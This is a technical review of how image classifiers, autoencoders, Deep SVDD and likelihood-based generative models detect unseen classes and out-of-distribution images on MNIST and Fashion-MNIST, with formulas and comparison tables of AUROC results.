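Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. With unlimited training data, the network with the lowest possible loss would be perfectly calibrated. A network that makes fewer errors on test images is presumably closer to that ideal, so its low confidence should be a more reliable warning. The softmax score treats low confidence as a sign of an unseen class, so more accurate networks should detect unseen classes better.

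The argument's weak point is that calibration on known classes doesn't guarantee low confidence on unseen ones. A classifier trained on the digits 0 through 8 could be perfectly calibrated on those digits and still label every 9 as a 4 with 99% confidence, because calibration is defined here only over the digits 0 through 8. The argument also assumes that networks respond to an unseen class much as they respond to a difficult image of a known class. The feature lengths that Vaze and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 suggest that networks often do.

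MNIST offers little support for the link between accuracy and AUROC, because accuracy there has almost no room to vary. Neal and colleagues' four detectors all classified 99.5% or 99.6% of the known digits correctly, yet their AUROCs ranged from 0.978 to 0.988. In Vaze and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of the baseline's accuracy across splits was 0.2 percentage points, or about 12 of the 6,000 known test images, while that of its AUROC was 1.3 points. On TinyImageNet, accuracy varied more than AUROC, with standard deviations of 4.8 and 1.4 points.

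The improved training raised the softmax baseline's AUROC on MNIST but lowered AUROC by 0.003 for counterfactual images and by 0.005 for ARPL. Vaze and colleagues note that the link between accuracy and AUROC looks less clear at very high accuracy. They suggest that AUROC may also be close to its maximum, which would hide any pattern, or that the link may weaken. The baseline's AUROC still varied noticeably between splits, so a ceiling on AUROC is probably not the whole explanation. For MNIST, accuracy on the known digits is a poor guide to how well a network will detect the held-out ones.

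Vaze and colleagues also proposed a harder set of tests, the Semantic Shift Benchmark. It uses ImageNet and collections of bird, car and aircraft images, and it grades held-out classes by their similarity to the known ones. On ImageNet, AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower for the more similar classes, but it fell by only about 0.6 points when the number of randomly chosen held-out classes rose from 1,000 to 10,000. Similarity mattered far more than the number of classes, which is all that openness measures.

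### Held-out garments

Neal and colleagues did not include Fashion-MNIST in their tests, and neither did Vaze and colleagues or the open-set tests in *TriScore*, so it lacks the same run of comparable results. Jia and Chan's experiments from 2021 are useful because they put both datasets through the same test, with six known classes and the same network design. The figures are average AUROCs over 30 runs:

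| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 0.914 | 0.741 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.926 | 0.718 |
| Triplet loss | 0.950 | 0.716 |
| ii loss | 0.958 | 0.768 |
| ii loss after pretraining | 0.957 | 0.780 |

All of these except OpenMax score an image by its distance to the nearest class mean. They differ in how the network learns its features. Triplet loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart. Hassen and Chan's ii loss pulls images towards their class mean and separates the means. For the pretraining, Jia and Chan rotated each training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained the network to reconstruct the upright original, without class labels.

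Every method did much worse on garments. Even the best method ranked 22% of the Fashion-MNIST pairs wrongly, compared with about 4% for MNIST. The gap is wider at thresholds a working system might use. Averaged over false-alarm rates up to 10%, the cross-entropy network detected 77% of the unseen digits but only 30% of the unseen garments, and OpenMax detected 59% of the digits and 16% of the garments.

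The main reason is probably that most random splits divide the similar tops between the known and held-out classes. Similarity among the known garments causes a separate problem. If a network divides its probability evenly between "shirt" and "T-shirt" for a known shirt, the softmax score is 0.5, and an unseen garment might score as high. The score can't distinguish an image that fits two known classes from one that fits none. Few digits are that ambiguous. Jia and Chan's results for known classes show the same difference, with an F1 score of 0.93 for digits and 0.77 for garments with the ii loss.

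Their network probably also lowered the garment results. It compresses each image into six features, and its AUROC for MNIST with cross-entropy was 0.926, below the 0.978 that Neal and colleagues had already reached with a softmax score. Classification accuracy has plenty of room to improve on Fashion-MNIST, unlike on MNIST, so better training might help here as it did on TinyImageNet. The 0.72 to 0.78 in the table therefore probably reflects the use of a small network from 2021 more than a limit on how well classifiers can detect held-out garments.

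## How do detectors trained without class labels perform?

The detectors described so far start from a classifier, so they need a digit or garment label for every training image. Other detectors need only a collection of normal images. When one digit is the normal class, the best of these now reach an average AUROC of 0.994 on MNIST. They do less well on Fashion-MNIST, and much less well on MNIST when several digits are normal.

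Labelled examples of anomalies would help. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On image data, the median label-free detector scored 0.360, while the best detector with labels for 1% of the anomalies scored 0.520. But in further tests on tabular data, specialised detectors that had learned from labelled anomalies could lose their lead when other kinds of anomaly appeared. The same could happen with a category that nobody foresaw, since it would always differ from the labelled anomalies.

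### Enclosing normal images in a sphere

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) trains a network to place all normal images near a single point in feature space. In *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018), Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues adapted it from SVDD, an older method that finds the smallest sphere around most of the training data but doesn't learn features. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes Deep SVDD's four-step procedure.

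1. Train an autoencoder on the normal images. An autoencoder is a network with two halves: an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers (the code), and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code.
2. Discard the decoder and average the codes of the training images. This average is the centre c, which stays fixed from now on.
3. Train the encoder further, to minimize the average squared distance between the codes and the centre.
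4. Score a new image by its squared distance to the centre.

The objective in step 3 and the detector score in step 4 are

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_l‖²

S(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

where φ(x) is the code of image x, n is the number of training images and W_l are the weights of layer l. The second sum keeps the weights small.

To map all 7s close to one point, the network has to ignore the differences between them and respond to what they share. An image without those shared features should then be mapped further away. But the objective is computed only on normal images, so it doesn't penalize the network for mapping unseen ones close to the same point.

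In the worst case, the network maps every image to the centre, which Ruff and colleagues call hypersphere collapse. If the network could move the centre during training, it could set all its weights to zero, give every image the same code and put the centre there. This would minimise the loss but make the detector useless, so the centre stays fixed. The network must also have no bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, because with them it can output the centre for any input. According to the survey *One-Class Classification* (2021), Ruff and colleagues also advise against bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose output levels off.

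*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found that, despite these precautions, Deep SVDD can still collapse under certain conditions. Saei and Arashloo list collapse among the problems that recent successors to Deep SVDD are meant to fix.

A second version of Deep SVDD also learns the sphere's radius R. Apart from the penalty on the weights, it minimizes

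R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² − R²)

so it shrinks the sphere but pays for each training image left outside. The setting ν limits the share of images outside, to at most about 10% for ν = 0.1. This version suits training data that may contain a few anomalies.

A sphere can also be the wrong shape for the training images' codes. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that they may leave much of it empty. Suppose the codes lie along a line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the sphere's centre is at (0, 0). An image from an unseen category, with its code at (0, 0.5), is off the line and far from most of the training codes. Yet its score, the squared distance from the centre, is only 0.25, lower than the 0.81 of a training image at (0.9, 0).

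### Reconstruction, distance and isolation

Many detectors keep the whole autoencoder and score an image by how badly it comes back:

S(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and training minimizes the same quantity over the normal images. An autoencoder trained on 7s should learn to store what distinguishes one 7 from another, such as slant and stroke width, and should have no way to store the loops of an 8. Ruff and colleagues object that this depends on the length of the code. With no compression the network can copy any image, and with total compression it can only return the average training image. The right length is somewhere in between, and normal images alone aren't enough to find it.

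Older methods compare images directly in some representation, the list of numbers that stands for an image, which can be its raw pixels or a network's features. Kernel density estimation gives a high score to images with few training images nearby:

S(x) = −log [(1/n) Σ exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / (2h²))]

The bandwidth h sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. When h is small, the nearest training image dominates the sum, so the score ranks images in much the same order as the distance to the nearest neighbour. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) instead fits a boundary separating the training data from the origin of a feature space. With the usual Gaussian kernel, it is equivalent to the original SVDD. Ruff and colleagues note that the computation for such kernel methods grows at least with the square of the number of images. The roughly 6,000 training images of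 one digit require a table of about 36 million similarities.

An isolation forest needs no distances. It picks a random pixel and a random brightness, divides a sample of training images into those above and below it, and continues dividing until each image is alone. After building many such trees, it counts how many divisions it takes to isolate a new image. Unusual images tend to need fewer. The score is

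S(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

where h(x) is the average number of divisions for image x, and c(n) is the number expected for a typical point in a sample of n. For samples of 256 images c(n) is about 10.2, so an image isolated after five divisions scores 0.71 and one isolated after fifteen scores 0.36.

When these methods work on raw pixels, they don't account for shape. A 1 shifted three pixels to the side is still a 1, but it shares few bright pixels with the original, so a detector may flag it as unfamiliar.

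### Images that an autoencoder reconstructs too well

An autoencoder is a useful detector only if it reconstructs unseen images worse than normal ones, and training does not test for this. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that a linear autoencoder, which only multiplies its input by fixed weights, perfectly reconstructs some points that are far from all training data.

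The proof starts from principal component analysis, which finds the d perpendicular directions along which the training data vary most. Let V be the matrix whose columns are unit vectors in these directions, and let the data be shifted so that their mean is zero. The reconstruction of x is then xVVᵀ, the closest point to x on the flat surface that these directions span. A fully trained linear autoencoder computes the same reconstruction, because its encoder is VC and its decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C, and their product is VVᵀ.

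Now take any point on that surface, a = kVᵀ, where k is any list of d numbers. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

aVVᵀ = kVᵀVVᵀ = kVᵀ = a

The point comes back unchanged, so its error is zero. This holds however large k is, so a point on the surface can lie arbitrarily far beyond the training data and still have zero error.

For example, suppose images have two pixels, which are about equally bright in the training images. A one-number code stores their average brightness. The training image (0.6, 0.4) is reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.02, but the point (100, 100) is reconstructed exactly, so it looks more normal than the training image.

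Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves linearly. Bouman and Heskes found such regions of low error in artificial two-dimensional data. Autoencoders with sigmoid units largely avoided them, but could reconstruct points between two clusters of training data too well.

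The proof isn't enough for MNIST, because pixel values have a fixed range and no image can be arbitrarily far from the others. Bouman and Heskes therefore trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers. Others had proposed that such failures happen because the network simply copies its input, which it can't do with so short a code. The short code also makes it easy to search the possible codes. Bouman and Heskes laid a grid over them, decoded each grid point into an image, ran that image through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error.

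The image at the code (−4.2, −5.2), outside the area that the training digits occupy, shares some features with the three digits but resembles none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47, about 600 times as much. The detector therefore ranks this image as more normal than every image it was trained on.

A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, also had a region of low error between the two classes. An image there mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any training image was 1.61. Another region of low error, at the edge of the 1s, was harmless because it contained 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which a good detector should accept.

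Bouman and Heskes searched for these images, and none is a held-out digit. The experiment shows that blind spots exist, but not how often an unseen digit falls into one. The comparison with training images is also somewhat uneven, because the decoder can produce any decoded image, whereas real handwriting has details that two numbers can't record. Decoded images that look like ordinary 7s would probably have low errors too.

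Whether the failure occurred also depended on the random seed and the choice of normal digits. In some cases, a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. A developer with only normal images can't reliably tell whether a network will fail on future images. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for images that cause this failure before relying on an autoencoder, using a grid if the code is short and gradient-based optimization if it is longer.

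### Why a 1 can pass while an 8 is caught

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trained on the same three digits and tested on the other seven. At a threshold that few images of the three training digits exceeded, the reconstruction error flagged 88% of the 8s but only 12% of the 1s.

Their explanation is geometric. Suppose that images are points in three dimensions, with one kind of normal image on the x-axis and another on the y-axis. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) exactly must also reconstruct their sum, (1, 1, 0), and every other point in the xy-plane exactly. If it reconstructs an unseen image at (0, 0, 1) as (0, 0, 0), the error makes that image detectable. An unseen image at (1, 1, 0) has no error, so the detector misses it even though it lies on neither axis.

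Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness. In their account, an 8 lies mostly outside the range of images the network learned to reconstruct, while a 1 lies inside it, between the normal digits. A nonlinear network could learn the axes without the plane, but ordinary training does not push it to do so, because it penalizes errors only on normal images.

A code that is too short causes the opposite problem. The network may lose the details that distinguish one normal digit from another, which raises the error on normal images. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893.

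To counter join blindness, Yamaç and colleagues add noise to normal images and train the network on an extra loss:

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

Here s is a normal image, s̃ its noisy copy, ŝ the network's reconstruction of s̃, and d a distance. The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean image. The second pushes it away from the noisy copy until the distance between them is at least α times the distance between the clean image and the noisy copy. If the noise moved the image by 2 units, α is 1 and the reconstruction is 0.5 units from the noisy copy, the second term is 1.5. When α = 0, the second term is zero and the model is an ordinary denoising autoencoder.

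They then freeze this network and train a second autoencoder on its codes in the same way, to remove codes that belong to none of the normal digits. The results for 4, 5 and 7, averaged over five seeds, were:

| Autoencoder | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two-number code, as in Bouman and Heskes | 0.866 |
| Nine-number code | 0.893 |
| Nine-number code with push and pull | 0.897 |
| The same with a second autoencoder | 0.909 |
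| The same with a sparsity penalty and masked training images | 0.929 |

Overall, the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 13.4% to 7.1%, and the longer code alone accounts for over 40% of that reduction. Adding a second autoencoder with ordinary training brought no further improvement.

In a separate analysis, Yamaç and colleagues also raised an alarm whenever the second autoencoder changed an image's code a lot. This alarm fired for 58% of the 1s, many of which looked like 7s after reconstruction. Using both this alarm and the reconstruction error missed 40% of the 1s, compared with 88% for the reconstruction error alone. The new alarm fired for only 12% of the 8s, because the first autoencoder had already removed what was unusual about them. The two alarms together missed 87% of the 9s, probably because a 9 differs little from a 4 with a closed top.

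How much the remedy helps depends on which digits are normal. With 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 as the normal digits, a plain autoencoder scored only 0.704, and push and pull with a second autoencoder raised this to 0.816. Adding the sparsity penalty lowered the score to 0.782, although the same penalty had helped when the normal digits were 4, 5 and 7. A developer would need images of the unseen digits to know whether to use the penalty. With 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 as the normal digits, which include the troublesome 1, the second autoencoder made almost no difference.

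Class labels seem to help a lot here. In the six-digit test, ordinary classifiers with a softmax score reached 0.96 to 0.99, though with different digits held out and different networks.

### One normal digit, in 2018 and 2026

Deep SVDD's original results are for the one-class setting, and Yamaç and colleagues list them next to their own. Each row of this table gives the AUROC for one normal digit against the other nine. The last column shows the results for their autoencoder with push and pull but without a second autoencoder.

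| Normal digit | Isolation forest (2018) | Autoencoder (2018) | Deep SVDD (2018) | Push and pull (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.854 | 0.917 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.899 | 0.867 | 0.919 | 0.991 |
| 4 | 0.927 | 0.865 | 0.949 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 0.855 | 0.782 | 0.885 | 0.993 |
| 6 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| 7 | 0.920 | 0.923 | 0.946 | 0.993 |
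| 8 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.939 | 0.985 |
| 9 | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.965 | 0.995 |
| Average | 0.923 | 0.897 | 0.948 | 0.994 |

In 2018, Deep SVDD outperformed the isolation forest on every digit except 0, where they tied. The one-class SVM averaged 0.913 and kernel density estimation 0.870. The autoencoder did worse on average than the isolation forest, which does not use the arrangement of the pixels.

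The autoencoder scored by reconstruction error and the four other methods in this comparison all had the most trouble when 5 was the normal class. Digits 2, 3 and 8 were also hard. The easiest normal classes were 0 and 1. People write 1s in much the same way, so 1s form a compact class and most other digits stand out against them. But 1s are among the hardest digits to detect when they are unseen and 4, 5 and 7 are normal.

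By 2026 these differences had nearly disappeared. The hardest digit is now 8, with 1.5% of pairs ranked wrongly. Adding a second autoencoder doesn't improve the average. This fits the geometric explanation, because when only one digit is normal, there is no space between normal classes to remove.

Most of the recent gain comes from training on damaged images. In Yamaç and colleagues' experiments, a plain autoencoder averaged 0.947, about the same as Deep SVDD in 2018. Training it to restore digits after patches had been cut out, rotated and pasted elsewhere raised the average to 0.985, and the push term added the rest of the gain. For handwriting, pasting patches seems to be a good way to approximate what an unfamiliar digit might look like.

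The 2026 figures are also somewhat inflated. Yamaç and colleagues tested each network every 20 training steps on a validation set that included the anomalous digits, and reported the test result for the version that scored best. They also chose α on validation data. A developer with only normal images couldn't make these choices. They selected the version of the plain autoencoder in the same way, so that selection doesn't explain the improvement over it.

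### One normal garment

Fashion-MNIST shows much less progress. GeoTrans, a method from 2018, trains a network to recognize how an image has been shifted, flipped or rotated, and treats images on which it does this poorly as anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues' table allows a comparison with their own results:

| Normal garment | GeoTrans (2018) | Push and pull (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirt/top | 0.994 | 0.951 |
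| Trouser | 0.976 | 0.989 |
| Pullover | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| Dress | 0.899 | 0.952 |
| Coat | 0.921 | 0.929 |
| Sandal | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| Shirt | 0.833 | 0.851 |
| Sneaker | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| Bag | 0.908 | 0.966 |
| Ankle boot | 0.992 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.935 | 0.948 |

Shirts were the hardest normal class in both years, and the AUROC for shirts rose by less than 0.02 over the eight years between them. Pullovers and coats, which resemble shirts, also remain difficult. Trousers, sneakers and ankle boots are easy because their outlines vary little. The 2018 figure for T-shirts looks oddly high, since no other method in the table exceeds 0.951 on that class.

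Most of the detectors in Park and colleagues' comparison use networks pretrained on large collections of photographs, but these networks have not solved the problem either. With one type of garment treated as normal, a nearest-neighbour score reached 0.942. The best detector, GeneralAD, which learns to tell normal features from artificially distorted ones, reached 0.952. Yamaç and colleagues' small autoencoder performs about the same as these two. Park and colleagues suggest that small grey images differ too much from photographs for methods to do consistently well on both.

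When half of the garment categories were treated as normal, Park and colleagues' own detector scored 0.883, practically the same as nearest neighbours at 0.882. Their detector combines two networks trained to imitate a pretrained one.

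## What happens when one whole dataset plays the unknown?

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train on all ten classes of one dataset, mix its test images with those of another dataset, and compute the AUROC as before. With MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this gives 10,000 images from known classes and 10,000 from unseen ones, and either dataset can serve as the unknown one.

The design goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper on the softmax score. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and reused existing datasets because earlier work on deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST and tested it on images from three other sources. The AUROC was 0.96 for handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot),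 0.95 for grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.85 for letters in printed typefaces (notMNIST). It was 0.90 for Gaussian noise, lower than for Omniglot even though the noise looks nothing like handwriting, and 0.99 for uniform noise.

Fashion-MNIST appeared a year later and soon became a standard partner for MNIST. Results depend on which of the two is used for training. *BALI* (2024), which proposes a way to estimate the uncertainty in a network's weights, reports almost perfect detection of garments after training on digits. After training on garments, the method had no clear advantage over dropout, an older technique that averages a network's predictions over runs with random units switched off. A plain softmax score reaches only about 0.73 in this setting. One likely reason is that known garments such as shirts and T-shirts are easily confused with each other, which also makes held-out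 garments harder to detect.

### Digits with a higher likelihood than clothes

A detector can use a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns the distribution of the training images and assigns each new image x a likelihood p(x), the model's probability density at x. The obvious score is −log p(x), since images unlike the training data should have low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can go badly wrong. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. It converts an image x through invertible steps into a list of numbers f(x) that should follow a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard normal one. The likelihood is then exact:

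log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around x. Papers usually report results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixels. This is roughly the number of bits per pixel that an ideal compressor built on the model would need, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST needed an average of 2.96 bits per pixel for test garments but only 1.83 for MNIST digits. Over 784 pixels, the average digit takes about 880 fewer bits than the average garment. The whole distribution of digits was shifted towards higher likelihoods, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. An all-black image needed only 0.34 bits per pixel, while random noise needed 8.69.

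The same inversion appeared with PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns a distribution over codes. When the datasets are swapped, Glow trained on MNIST gives garments a lower likelihood than digits, as expected. The researchers found the same asymmetry between CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN the higher likelihood, but a model trained on SVHN does not favour CIFAR-10.

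### An explanation from means and variances

To explain this, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around a point x₀. Let p* be the distribution of the training images and q that of the other dataset. The difference in average log-likelihood is then

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ∇log p(x₀)ᵀ (E_q[x] − E_p*[x]) + ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

The first term depends on the difference between the two average images. The second depends on how widely each dataset spreads around x₀, as measured by the matrices Σ. If x₀ is the mean of both datasets, the first term is zero. The curvature ∇² log p is negative around a peak, so a dataset that is less spread out than the training data gets a higher average likelihood.

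Single-pixel images show how this works. Suppose the training values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is the matching normal distribution, so log p(x) is −x²/2 plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, log p(x) averages −0.5 on the training data and −0.125 on other data with mean 0 and variance 0.25, so the other data look more probable. If the model is instead trained on the narrower data, log p(x) is −2x² plus a constant. Without the constant, it averages −0.5 on the narrow data and −2 on the wide data, so the training data now look more probable.

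For a version of Glow in which the stretching term is the same for every image, the researchers could work out the second term. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the other dataset, the difference is

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²)

The three figures are how much lower SVHN's total pixel variance is than CIFAR-10's in each colour channel. The α's come from the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of p_z. The expression can't be negative, so the formula predicts that SVHN will have the higher likelihood whatever weights the network learns. Two experiments are consistent with this prediction. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not remove the inversion, and moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets.

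The argument assumes that a quadratic describes the log-likelihood well across both datasets, an approximation the researchers themselves call crude. The calculation also leaves out how pixels vary together, and it requires equal means, which CIFAR-10 and SVHN roughly have but MNIST and Fashion-MNIST do not. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the averages programmers commonly use to normalise the two datasets are about 0.13 for MNIST and 0.29 for Fashion-MNIST, so the first term doesn't vanish for this pair. That term probably also favours the digits, since the likelihood is so high for an all-black image. Nalisnick and colleagues plot the means and variances of the two greyscale datasets but calculate the formula only for the colour pair.

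A later explanation doesn't need equal means. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an exact identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. For training data P, other data Q and a model p_θ,

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

The entropy H is the average number of bits it takes to encode a dataset under a perfect model, and KL is the number of extra bits caused by using p_θ instead. A likelihood-based detector works only if the left side is positive. The left side can be negative when Q has much less entropy than P, even if p_θ fits P well.

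Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on MNIST needed 1.26 bits per pixel for digits, so the entropy of digits is at most about 1.26. The model trained on garments needed 1.83 for the same digits, so at least 0.57 bits per pixel are a penalty for using the wrong model. Even with this penalty, digits need fewer bits than garments, which are so much more detailed that they need 2.96 bits per pixel even from a model trained on them.

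*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes the problem mainly to how the models are built and trained. The inversion was most severe in models with convolutional networks or coupling layers, which transform one half of the input using the other half. It still occurred in more flexible flows built from dense networks, but less often. Kim and Yoon cite two 2021 papers showing that the inversion can occur even when a model matches the training distribution perfectly, so architecture can't be the whole cause.

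### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked at which pixels produce the high likelihoods. They used PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, which multiplies the probability of each pixel given the earlier ones:

log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1})

A black pixel surrounded by black is easy to predict, so it takes few bits to encode. Across images, log-likelihood correlated at 0.85 with the share of pixels that were exactly zero. Digits have more empty background than garments, which can raise their likelihood by more than their unfamiliar strokes lower it.

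Suppose a background pixel takes 0.1 bits to encode, a pixel on a garment 6 bits, and a pixel on an unfamiliar digit 8 bits. An image with a garment covering 400 of its 784 pixels then takes about 2,440 bits. An image with a digit covering 150 pixels takes only about 1,260, although each pixel on the digit is more surprising than one on the garment.

Ren and colleagues' remedy is a second model, p₀, with the same architecture. They train it on garments in which a random share of the pixels has been replaced with other values. This destroys most of the detail and leaves general statistics such as the amount of background. The detector score compares the two models:

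S(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x)

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels when we subtract the second model's bits from the first's. Suppose the second model assigns 0.1 bits to a background pixel and 7 to any other. The garment then scores 400 × (6 − 7) = −400 and the digit scores 150 × (8 − 7) = 150, so the digit is now the more suspicious image.

The results with Fashion-MNIST as the training data and MNIST as the unknown, averaged over repeated runs, were:

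| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 |
| Five generative models combined (WAIC) | 0.221 |
| Classifier of real against noisy garments | 0.455 |
| Softmax score | 0.734 |
| Twenty classifiers averaged | 0.857 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 |
| Likelihood ratio, noise only | 0.973 |
| Likelihood ratio, noise and a penalty on large weights | 0.994 |

Raw likelihood ranks 91% of the pairs wrongly, and the best ratio ranks 0.6% wrongly. But the ratio requires choosing the share of replaced pixels and the strength of the penalty. Ren and colleagues tuned both without the digits, using notMNIST, whose letters are also unfamiliar to a model of clothes and resemble digits more than clothes do. They note that simulated unfamiliar images can also be used for tuning.

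Others had trouble repeating some of these results. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) could not reproduce the likelihood ratio's figures with the published code, and its own method reached an AUROC of 0.826 on this pair. WAIC, which subtracts the disagreement among several models from their average log-likelihood, scored 0.766 in its original paper, but Ren and colleagues reported 0.221.

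### Correcting for complexity

A background model takes extra training. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) replaced the background model with an ordinary image compressor. They suspected that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. To test this, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until the image was one flat colour, and the likelihood rose at each step. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was between −0.75 and −0.78.

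Their score subtracts the compressed size from the model's cost, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where d is the number of dimensions and L(x) is the length of the compressed file divided by d. If a model needs 1.8 bits per dimension for a digit and the compressor 1.5, the score is 0.3. A garment that costs 3.0 and compresses to 3.6 scores −0.6. A compressor in effect assigns a probability of 2 to the power of minus the file length, so this too is a likelihood ratio, with a general-purpose model in place of p₀.

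Serrà and colleagues describe the score as parameter-free, but someone has to choose the compressor. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC depended heavily on that choice:

| Compressor | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| FLIF | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| PNG | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| JPEG2000 | 0.493 | 0.687 |

With the same garment models, the AUROC was at least 0.997 for all ten other test sets, including Omniglot, photographs and noise, with all three compressors. The choice of compressor mattered only for digits, where the detector was no better than chance with JPEG2000 and Glow. A developer can choose a compressor without using unseen images by picking the one that makes the smallest files. Here that was almost always FLIF, which was also the best of the three on digits.

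*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Its complexity-corrected ratio performed about as well as the best detectors based on other generative models.

### Images that are too probable

A third repair treats an unusually high likelihood as suspicious, because in many dimensions the most probable point can be quite unlike anything the model generates. A standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie close to √784 = 28 units away, because the thin shell at that distance contains vastly more space than the region around the centre. The region where samples fall is called the typical set. For a model of Fashion-MNIST, an all-black image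 seems to lie outside this set, since the model gives it the highest density of any tested image but doesn't generate it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for a batch of M images. It raises an alarm if

|(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H| > ε

H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images. To set ε, they drew many batches of known images from a validation set and chose a value that few of those batches exceeded. The table shows the share of unseen batches that the test flagged after training on Fashion-MNIST:

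| Model | Unseen images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| VAE | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| Glow | notMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | notMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE | notMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The test also flagged 1% to 5% of batches of known garments. Larger batches help because random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of M. But PixelCNN gave notMNIST letters almost the same range of likelihoods as garments, so a larger batch can't separate the two.

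As Serrà and colleagues point out, the typicality test needs batches of one type of image. A single digit among 24 garments would barely change the average, so the test is better at detecting that a whole source has changed, as with a faulty scanner, than at detecting an occasional unfamiliar object. Serrà and colleagues' comparison of AUROCs lists the test at 0.140 for this pair, but 0.140 is actually the fraction of two-image batches that the test flagged when using Glow.

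A version for single images scores each image by how far its log-likelihood lies above or below the training average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.998 for MNIST and 0.987 for Fashion-MNIST but only 0.458 for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The rule detected images that were much too simple but failed on photographs of ordinary complexity.

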